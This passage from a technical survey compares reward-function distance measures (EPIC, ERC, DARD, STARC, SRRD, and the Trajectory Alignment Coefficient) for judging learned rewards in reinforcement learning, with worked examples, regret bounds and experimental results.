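The bound is loose in general. An agent that earned the root-mean-square reward at every step would have a return of ‖R_A‖₂/(1 − γ), and the bound is that return multiplied by 16K and by the distance. K is never below 1, so at any distance above 1/16 the bound allows a loss larger than this agent's whole return. The theorem is still useful because it shows regret falls to zero as the distance does, even in an environment the evaluator has never seen, as long as the coverage is adequate. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous states and actions if the rewards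 change smoothly.

A large distance does not imply large regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards. No distance between rewards can therefore give a lower bound that holds in all environments. The paper also has a less extreme case, a 3-by-3 grid with two rewards called Path and Cliff. The best policy is the same for both if the agent always moves where it intends. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cell that costs 4. The EPIC distance is 0.27, which warns of the difference even when rollouts without slipping would show none. (By a stricter criterion, which asks for bounds on regret from both sides, EPIC fails and the later STARC distances succeed.)

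EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so an evaluator can use a substitute when the true reward is hard to query. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.06 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.11 of the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, as with real users, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods use the same biased labels, because they may all make the same mistake.

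### Correlating episode returns instead

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with episode return correlation (ERC), a simpler distance based on the scatter plots of learned against true returns in the T-REX and Atari work. ERC applies the same Pearson formula as EPIC, but to the returns of whole episodes. It needs no canonicalisation, and it ignores scale and any constant added to every return.

Shaping can break it when episodes start in different states, because shaping shifts a complete episode's return by an amount that depends on the starting state.

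Suppose two episodes start on the left and two on the right, with returns of 0 and 2 on each side. Shaping with a potential of 4 at the right-hand start changes the right-hand returns to −4 and −2. The correlation with the original returns falls to 0.45, so ERC gives a distance of 0.53 between two equivalent rewards. Shaping can also make opposite rewards look alike. Suppose another reward gives the four episodes returns of 2, 0, 2 and 0, which have a correlation of −1 with the original returns. If both rewards are shaped with a potential of 40 at the right-hand start, the correlation becomes 0.995 and the distance drops from 1 to 0.05, because the starting state now accounts for nearly all the variation in returns.

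In PointMass, an agent starts at a random position and accelerates left or right along a line. One reward gives 1 near the centre, and an equivalent reward adds the change in distance from the centre at each step. The distance between these two rewards was 0.56 under ERC and less than 0.001 under EPIC. A third measure uses gradient descent to search for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to the other. It gave a distance of 0.58 because the search did not find that version.

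ERC did better in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where all the rewards had similar shaping. In Hopper, it even reflected a similarity that EPIC missed. ERC gave a smaller distance between a running reward and a backflip reward when both rewarded movement in the same direction, whereas EPIC gave about 0.71 regardless of direction. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in some cases because it is easy to compute, but they advise against using it alone.

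### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

PointMaze was the main test of whether the distance predicts what a trained agent will do. In this simulated task, a point must travel around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data, all generated by an oracle with access to the true reward:

- Regress fits a network directly to the true reward of each transition.
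- Pref learns from comparisons between clips of five steps, following Christiano and colleagues.
- AIRL SO and AIRL SA use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward network learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from a learner's behaviour while the learner trains on that reward. The SO version sees only states, and the SA version also sees actions.

Pref trained on five million time steps, far more data than a person could label. A penalty on the size of its outputs largely determined the scale of the learned reward, and Gleave and colleagues found that the exact strength of this penalty didn't matter.

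They measured each distance under three coverage distributions, which came from a policy that takes random actions, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run straight into it. The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward and the new policies' average true returns over nine runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

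| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL SO | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL SA | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

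The two rewards within 0.1 of the true reward produced good policies in both mazes, and the two AIRL rewards produced bad ones. AIRL SA's distances are above 0.71, so its canonical reward is negatively correlated with the true one. Gleave and colleagues also report that distance and regret fell together as the reward networks trained. The distance clearly separates good rewards from bad ones here, but four rewards in one task are too few to show how well it distinguishes rewards of similar quality. Regress was closer to the true reward than Pref was under every distribution, yet Pref's policies did better in the altered maze.

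They even did better there than policies trained on the true reward. The 95% confidence intervals are −5.22 to −4.88 for Pref and −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Someone who judged the rewards only by these returns would have ranked an imperfect reward above the true one.

The AIRL results include a false positive of the kind that worried Gleave and colleagues. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions that the first policies made, but not on those that a new policy makes early in training. The reward learned for Hero in the Atari experiments had the same weakness.

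EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions, and each distance varied by less than a factor of two. ERC was less stable: its distance between Pref and the true reward was 0.025 under random behaviour but 0.360 under the expert's, presumably because the expert's episodes have similar returns, so small errors change the correlation a lot.

More extreme distributions did affect EPIC. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, Regress had a distance of 0.705, as if it were almost unrelated to the true reward, while AIRL SA had a distance of 0.558. Gleave and colleagues report that only one of four such distributions changed EPIC's ranking, but their figures also show the two AIRL rewards swapping ranks when the data came from a policy that moves toward the corner opposite the goal.

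### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat these measures. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. That state is far from the start, on the opposite side of the wall, and off the best route to the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches it, and the expert does so even less often.

| Coverage distribution | EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward |
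|---|---|
| Random | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Mixture | 0.397 |

Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Under random behaviour, however, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than Regress or Pref, both of which trained good policies. Under the expert's behaviour, it was indistinguishable from the true reward. Only a mixture of the two behaviours revealed the difference, because the expert's actions often take the agent around the wall and the random actions then make it wander there.

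The random figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.0035 to 0.035. This is consistent with the estimate depending on how many sampled episodes go near the mirage. More samples would narrow the interval, but the estimate would stay small because so little random behaviour involves the mirage.

This does not contradict the regret bound. The bound requires the coverage distribution to include the transitions of both best policies, and the best policy under Mirage goes to the mirage. The same thing happens with the two-state robot. If the evaluator compares rewards only on moves that start at the dock, the canonical values are −1.5 and 1.5 for the true reward and −0.5 and 0.5 for the third reward. These correlate perfectly, so the distance is 0 instead of 0.75, even though the best policies differ.

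Gleave and colleagues warn in their slides that EPIC overestimates how similar two rewards are when coverage is narrow and underestimates it when coverage is broad. When they drew states and next states independently, so that most transitions were physically impossible, the distances of Regress and Pref rose to about 0.4, even though both rewards trained good policies. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

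That advice is hard to follow when nobody knows where a learned reward goes wrong. The mixture worked in PointMaze partly because the expert's route passes within reach of the mirage. Training a policy can help find such errors because it steers the agent towards states with high learned reward. In this experiment, the agent did badly enough to reveal the flaw. An evaluator can combine the two methods by adding the trained policy's rollouts to the coverage distribution. This is much slower than using EPIC alone, but it covers the transitions that the regret bound requires and that random and expert behaviour may miss.

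### EPIC distances for rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to evaluate reward code that language models write and revise over several rounds. It compared the best reward from each round with the reward supplied with the task, on ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks. The average distances were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World and 0.3 to 0.45 on MuJoCo. Random rewards scored 0.65 and 0.74 respectively, so the models' rewards resembled the supplied ones.

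A smaller distance to the supplied reward did not mean better performance, though. The Spearman correlation between distance and the trained policy's rank on the same task was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. If distance strongly predicted performance, the correlation would be large and negative. On individual tasks, the correlation reached −0.4 and +0.4. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method.

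This result is compatible with the one from PointMaze, where the good and bad rewards were much further apart. At a distance of 0.2, the regret bound allows a loss of more than three times the return of an agent that earns a reward of root-mean-square size at every step, so it is too loose to show which of two such rewards is better. Several different rewards can also teach an agent the same task, as Path and Cliff do in a grid without slipping. The choice of coverage may also have contributed, because all the transitions came from competent policies, and in PointMaze only the expert's transitions hid Mirage completely.

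## STARC: a distance that is zero only when policies are ordered alike

EPIC ignores positive scaling and potential shaping because neither changes the best policy in any environment. In a single known environment, a third kind of change also makes no difference to an agent, but EPIC counts it as an error. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of distances that ignore only these three kinds of change.

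### Rewards that order all policies alike

Suppose the robot that works between a dock and a shelf has unreliable wheels. It can wait and stay where it is, or drive and end up at the dock or the shelf with equal probability. The true reward, Arrive, is 4 when a drive from the dock ends at the shelf and 0 otherwise. Another reward, Return, is 4 when a drive from the dock ends back at the dock and 0 otherwise.

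A drive from the dock earns 2 on average under both rewards, and the robot cannot influence where it ends up. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under Arrive as under Return. Return is a redistribution of Arrive over next states, which means that the average reward of each action in each state is the same:

$$\sum_x \tau(x\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,x)=\sum_x \tau(x\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,x)$$

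Here τ(x | s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state x. Impossible transitions have no weight in this average, so redistribution can change their rewards freely, and in a deterministic environment these are the only rewards it can change.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, in a given environment, two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. They use the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy makes each transition. Expected return is therefore linear in these weights, and if two linear functions order all the achievable weights the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the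 multiple, and shaping in the starting states accounts for the constant. Any remaining difference leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so it must come from shaping and redistribution, the only changes that have this property.

Arrive and Return agree on the order of policies but disagree on the order of some trajectories, whereas the two rewards in the first section agreed on trajectories and disagreed on policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for trajectories from the same starting state, shaping and positive scaling multiply every return by a positive number and add a constant, which preserves the trajectories' order. Redistribution can reverse that order. A scripted teacher that compares a drive that reached the shelf with one that did not prefers the successful drive under Arrive and the failed one under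 Return. On such pairs, Return would have a pairwise accuracy of zero, although in theory it trains as good an agent as Arrive does.

A measure that penalises redistribution can also be unfair to methods that learn from demonstrations. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), when demonstrators choose actions by a standard noisy rule, even a complete description of their behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. So a learner that makes no mistakes may still learn Return instead of Arrive.

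The two rewards are equivalent only while the wheels are unreliable. If an engineer repairs the robot so that every drive from the dock reaches the shelf, a robot trained on Return earns nothing for driving. A distance that uses the environment's dynamics can therefore change when those dynamics change.

### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's samples include impossible jumps between distant states, for which a learned reward may be badly wrong. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

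$$C_{\text{DARD}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,A,X)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s',A,Y) - R(X,A,Y)\right]$$

A is a random action, X is a state the agent could reach from s, and Y is one it could reach from s′. As in EPIC, the shaping terms cancel, and the distance is computed from the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, where a simulated arm must touch a target. They compared the true reward with one that matched it up to shaping on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. They also learned Regress and Pref rewards, as Gleave and colleagues did in PointMaze. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, they fitted Regress to the shaped true reward. The table shows distances from the true reward under random behaviour,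 averaged over five runs.

| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Trained agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regress | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Pref | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regress | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Pref | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

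On Reacher, EPIC rated Pref as closer to the true reward than Regress, although the agent trained with Pref performed far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly. When Wulfe and colleagues trained Regress on the kind of random state pairs that EPIC uses, its EPIC distance on Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014, so the impossible transitions had clearly caused the high distance. Their choice of input features that are very sensitive to large jumps had made the problem worse in that task.

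DARD's values are hard to interpret across tasks. On Reacher, a reward at a distance of 0.064 produced an agent that failed, while on Bouncing Balls a reward at 0.110 produced an agent that beat the 9.6 earned by an agent trained on the unshaped true reward. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps under a smooth reward. Noise in the learned reward can then hide the small differences that DARD measures.

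Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD has no proven bound on regret and that its last term can still involve impossible transitions, because Y follows s′ rather than X. They construct a three-state loop in which every policy earns zero under two rewards, but the DARD distance between those rewards is positive. The example requires a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues avoided such transitions by sampling from the environment.

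### Building a STARC distance

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. An evaluator builds one of these distances in three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c that removes shaping and redistribution but changes nothing else.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size n, to remove the scale. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance m between the two results.

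$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The easiest canonicalisation to compute is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The evaluator picks any fixed policy as a reference and calculates V(s), its expected return from each state under the reward in question. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\sum_x \tau(x\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,x)+\gamma V(x)\bigr)-V(s)$$

This is the amount gained or lost by taking action a once and then following the reference policy, instead of following it from the start. Averaging over the next state removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the terms that shaping adds to the reward.

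In the robot example, γ is 0.5 and the reference policy always waits. A third reward, Park, is 2 for waiting at the shelf and 0 otherwise. The reference policy has value 0 in every state under Arrive and Return, but under Park its value is 4 at the shelf and 0 at the dock.

| State and action | Arrive, canonical | Return, canonical | Park, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dock, drive | 2 | 2 | 1 |
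| shelf, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shelf, drive | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Driving from the shelf earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 2 on average, or 1 after discounting. Continuing to wait was worth 4, so the difference is −3.

If n is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), Arrive and Return both become (0, 1, 0, 0), so the distance between them is zero. Park becomes (0, 0.32, 0, −0.95), which is 1.17 from Arrive on a scale from 0 to 2. If we halve Arrive and shape it with a potential of 4 at the shelf, the canonical values are already (0, 1, 0, 0) before we divide by n, so this copy is also at distance zero from Arrive.

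With uniform distributions, the EPIC distances from Arrive are 0.80 for Return and 0.72 for Park, on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC therefore places Return, which is equivalent to Arrive, further away than Park, which leads to different behaviour.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask what happens if an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under the learned reward R₂. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the true and the learned reward. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

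$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2)$$

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true return. Soundness means a small distance rules out losing a large part of this gap.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\ge L\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2)$$

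Completeness means that a large distance always reflects a possible loss. (The definition also requires a distance of zero when all policies are equally good under both rewards.)

These conditions cover every pair of policies, not just the best ones. Suppose the robot starts at the dock or the shelf with equal probability. Under Park, its best policy is to drive from the dock and wait at the shelf. The true return of that policy, under Arrive, is below the maximum by a third of the range of true returns. Always waiting has a return of 2 under Park and always driving has a return of 0, but under Arrive always waiting is the worst policy and always driving is the best. An agent that switches from always driving to always waiting therefore improves its learned return while its true return falls from the maximum to the minimum. Comparisons between policies that aren't the best matter because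 training often stops before an agent finds the best one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorems show only that they exist, so a distance of 0.1 cannot be converted into a number of points lost.

EPIC is not sound in this sense, because redistribution can hide a disagreement between reward functions. Suppose a drive from the dock earns 50 under reward A if the robot reaches the shelf and −46 if it does not, an average of 2. Under reward B, these outcomes earn 46 and −50, an average of −2. All other rewards are zero. The robot should always drive from the dock under A and never under B, so a robot trained on B gets the worst possible return under A. The EPIC distance between A and B is only 0.03, because their rewards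 are almost the same, while the STARC distance is 2, the maximum. Larger rewards with the same averages would bring the EPIC distance closer to zero without reducing the loss.

EPIC's regret bound still holds. It is proportional to the root mean square of the reward, which is about 24 for A, and here it allows a loss of up to 95 points, while the actual loss is 2. Skalse and colleagues extend a bound of this kind to all pairs of policies, but they object that it measures the loss against the size of the reward numbers rather than against the most that the robot's choices can gain or lose, which is 2 points here.

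EPIC is not complete either, as Arrive and Return show. Suppose each also gave 0.1 for the other outcome. They would then order all policies alike in every environment, because only driving from the dock would ever earn reward, and that reward would always be positive. Their EPIC distance would still be 0.79. EPIC's incompleteness therefore can't be defended just by saying that it makes no assumptions about the dynamics and that the original Return really is a bad reward for a robot with working wheels.

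### A test in random environments

To test how well the distances predict regret, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, where a typical action could lead to about five states. In each environment they drew pairs of random rewards, some with shaping or a change of scale, and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps so that some comparisons involved similar rewards. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair they found the best policy under each reward, calculated how much it lost under the other reward as a share of the range, and averaged the two losses.

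They tested 223 measures, including many combinations of canonicalisation, size and distance. The table gives the correlation with regret for two norms, each used for both size and distance. The weighted version weights each transition by its probability.

| Canonicalisation | Plain L2 norm | Weighted L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
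| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 |

STARC predicted regret clearly better than EPIC and DARD did with their original norms. Weighting transitions by their probability closed more than half of the gap, which suggests that much of EPIC's disadvantage came from comparing rewards on transitions that hardly ever happen. An evaluator who followed Gleave and colleagues' advice to use plausible transitions would avoid some of this disadvantage.

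The choice of norm also matters within the STARC family. Correlations for its members ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, even though the theory treats them all as equivalent up to constants. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. The experiment used only tables of random numbers as rewards, with an independent value for each next state, and no learned rewards. Such tables probably make redistribution more important than it is in most designed tasks.

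### Estimating the distance on a continuous task

In the small environments, a computer can calculate V exactly. For continuous states, Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V for a policy that acts at random, then estimated the norms from sampled transitions. They tried this on Reacher with rewards they wrote by hand.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
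|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the first is too high, since the true distance is 0. The paper attributes this to adding up absolute values, which means that noise always increases the estimate. But the estimate in the last row is too low, since the true distance there is 2. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both rows. Such errors make any two rewards look less related, which moves every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. VAL is vulnerable to these errors because it subtracts one estimated value from another, and the difference may be much smaller than either value.

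An evaluator who gets an estimate of 0.9 on such a task therefore can't tell whether the learned reward is equivalent to the true reward or only roughly similar. To estimate how much distance noise alone produces, the evaluator could measure the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, as in the first row. Rankings of rewards are more trustworthy than the estimated distances themselves, as long as the differences are large compared with the noise.

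### Comparing rewards from few recorded transitions

An evaluator sometimes has only a log of transitions and their rewards, and cannot query the reward of any other transition. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent moving one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid makes fewer than 400 different transitions, while the grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states. Computing EPIC's averages requires the rewards for all of those pairs.

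In a demonstration with eight states, every transition had a reward of 1 plus random shaping, so correct canonicalisation would always give the same value. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), replaces EPIC's independent draws with successors that occur in the log. Let R̄(X, Y) be the average reward for moving from the states X to the states Y. The canonical reward is then

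$$\begin{aligned}C(s,a,s')={}&R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R(s',S_1)-\bar R(s,S_2)-\gamma\bar R(S_3,S_4)\\&+\gamma^2\bar R(S_1,S_5)-\gamma\bar R(S_2,S_6)\\&+\gamma\bar R(S_3,S_6)-\gamma^2\bar R(S_4,S_5)\end{aligned}$$

S₁ contains the successors of s′, and S₂ contains the successors of s. S₃ contains all the states where logged transitions start, and S₄ contains their successors. S₅ and S₆ contain the successors of S₁ and S₂, respectively. The terms on the first line resemble EPIC's, but they don't cancel all the shaping because the four groups of states differ. The other four terms cancel the rest. Only the last two involve transitions that the log may lack, though it contains at least some of them.

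Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping that remains when such jumps are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The comparison slightly favours SRRD, because the error is relative to the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

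Simulations on 20-by-20 grids compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, using transitions recorded separately for each from a random policy. The distance between the two should have been zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however long it ran, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

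A distance could pass that test by being small for every pair of rewards, so a second experiment checked whether SRRD could distinguish between rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected or learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified the agent behind each reward from its nearest neighbours. They used seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its lead was often only a few percentage points, but for one kind of reward in a simulated drone battle its accuracy was 78.3%, against 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC.

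Neither experiment measured regret. SRRD also doesn't remove redistribution, so its distance between Arrive and Return may not be zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test it against STARC, on the grounds that computing V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. Estimating V does add computation, since the evaluator must repeat it for every reward. But evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require searching for good behaviour, so it can't fail from too little exploration, as training can.

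## Rank measures in current use: the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and its relatives

EPIC, STARC and SRRD all require a known reward for comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler measure that needs only a person's preferences. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's tau-b between a person's ranking of behaviour and the ranking by return under a candidate reward. When a ground-truth reward exists, a ranking by its returns can replace the person's ranking, and several papers from 2026 test learned rewards this way.

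### What the coefficient ranks

The items ranked are probability distributions over trajectories, which can represent a single trajectory, a policy or a gamble between outcomes. The reward function orders them by expected discounted return.

In an example from the paper, a safe drive has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person agrees with the order of the three outcomes but would rather leave the car parked than take the gamble. TAC is 1 on the three outcomes alone. With the gamble as a fourth item, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, and TAC falls to 0.67. The reward would match the person's ranking only if the crash had a return below −90.

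Ranking gambles tests how far apart the outcomes are, which ranking single trajectories cannot do. The 2026 papers that use TAC to test learned rewards mostly rank single trajectories, so they lose this advantage.

Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ pairs are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs are tied only in the person's ranking. Then

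$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

TAC ignores pairs tied in both rankings. A pair tied in only one ranking lowers TAC less, on average, than a pair ordered at random. If a reward orders six of ten pairs correctly and ties the other four, TAC is 0.77. If it ordered those four at random and got two right, TAC would be 0.6. TAC is undefined for a reward that gives every trajectory the same return, because the denominator is zero.

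The person does not have to compare every pair, but with few pairs each label has a large effect on TAC. For example, if someone makes two comparisons and the reward matches only one of them, TAC is 0.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves TAC unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential shaping preserves the order of all items exactly when they share the same distribution of starting states. Single trajectories from different starting states don't meet this condition, so harmless shaping can lower TAC, as it can lower episode return correlation. Redistribution over next states can also reverse the order of single trajectories, but it leaves TAC unchanged if each item is the whole distribution of trajectories that a policy produces.

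Since a policy is a distribution over trajectories, a person can also rank policies without any ground truth by watching a few episodes of each. But a small sample can mislead. Someone who watches five episodes of a policy that crashes in 10% of episodes has a 59% chance of seeing no crash, and may then rank it as high as a safe policy.

### Two studies with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated task for which practitioners in earlier work had struggled to design good rewards. When they saw TAC alongside the reward functions, they chose a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often than when they saw the reward functions alone. TAC also reduced their reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the eleven (82%)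 preferred having it.

The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task. Another eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the TAC.

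Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of episodes for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it. The difference is statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.042), but the groups are tiny. The five success rates in the group without TAC have a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, so four of the rewards must have almost never led to a landing and one must have almost always done so. A second successful reward would have doubled that group's average.

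The participants without TAC could have counted the wrongly ordered pairs themselves, since they had the returns. The study therefore suggests that a summary score helps people use information they already have. Participants changed the weights only slightly less often with TAC (44 times on average) than without it (50 times), but the group with TAC reported a workload about 30% lower.

### Training a reward to maximise the coefficient

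To avoid tuning by hand, Muslimani and colleagues turned TAC into a training loss called Soft-TAC. TAC itself gives a learner nothing to follow, because a small change in the reward usually leaves every pair in the same order. Soft-TAC replaces the count of correct pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns:

$$L=1-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k\tanh\left(\alpha\left[G(\tau_k^{(1)})-G(\tau_k^{(2)})\right]\right)$$

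Here yₖ is 1 if the label favours the first trajectory and −1 if it favours the second. As α increases, each term gets closer to a simple count of right or wrong.

Soft-TAC differs from the Bradley-Terry loss mainly in how it treats wrong labels. If α is 1 and the learned returns contradict a label by 5 points, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 5 and the Soft-TAC loss is about 2. At 10 points, the Bradley-Terry loss rises to 10 and the Soft-TAC loss stays at 2. A mislabelled pair with an obvious winner, which B-Pref's Mistake teacher often produces, therefore has little influence under Soft-TAC.

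Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels do not change which rewards minimise the expected loss, provided that the labels for each pair are right more than half the time and some available reward orders every pair correctly. Because this guarantee is about expected loss, a few hundred labels, one for each pair, may still give the wrong order. The guarantee also covers only the order of trajectories, not the spacing between them, which affects choices between gambles.

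In the experiments, rewards trained with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles. An evaluator who uses Soft-TAC for training can still use TAC as a test, but only on pairs the learner has not seen.

### R4: high coefficients and low returns

In *B-Pref*, readers could compare PEBBLE's learned reward with the true one only by eye. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) measured the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of PEBBLE's learned reward while testing their own method, R4.

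R4 learns a reward function from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, it takes one trajectory from each rating class and ranks them by learned return, using a smooth approximation to sorting. It minimises the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3. Any reward that puts the classes in the right order has a loss of zero, however it orders trajectories within a class.

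Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with PEBBLE, with two later methods that also learn from comparisons (SURF and QPA), and with an earlier method for ratings (RbRL). Simulated teachers labelled clips by the true reward. The table gives TAC between the learned and true rewards, and the agents' true return at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL | R4 |
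|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | TAC | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| | Return | 246 | 367 | 627 | 77 | 737 |
| Cheetah, run | TAC | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| | Return | 464 | 496 | 502 | 111 | 748 |
| Humanoid, stand | TAC | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.63 |
| | Return | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 537 |

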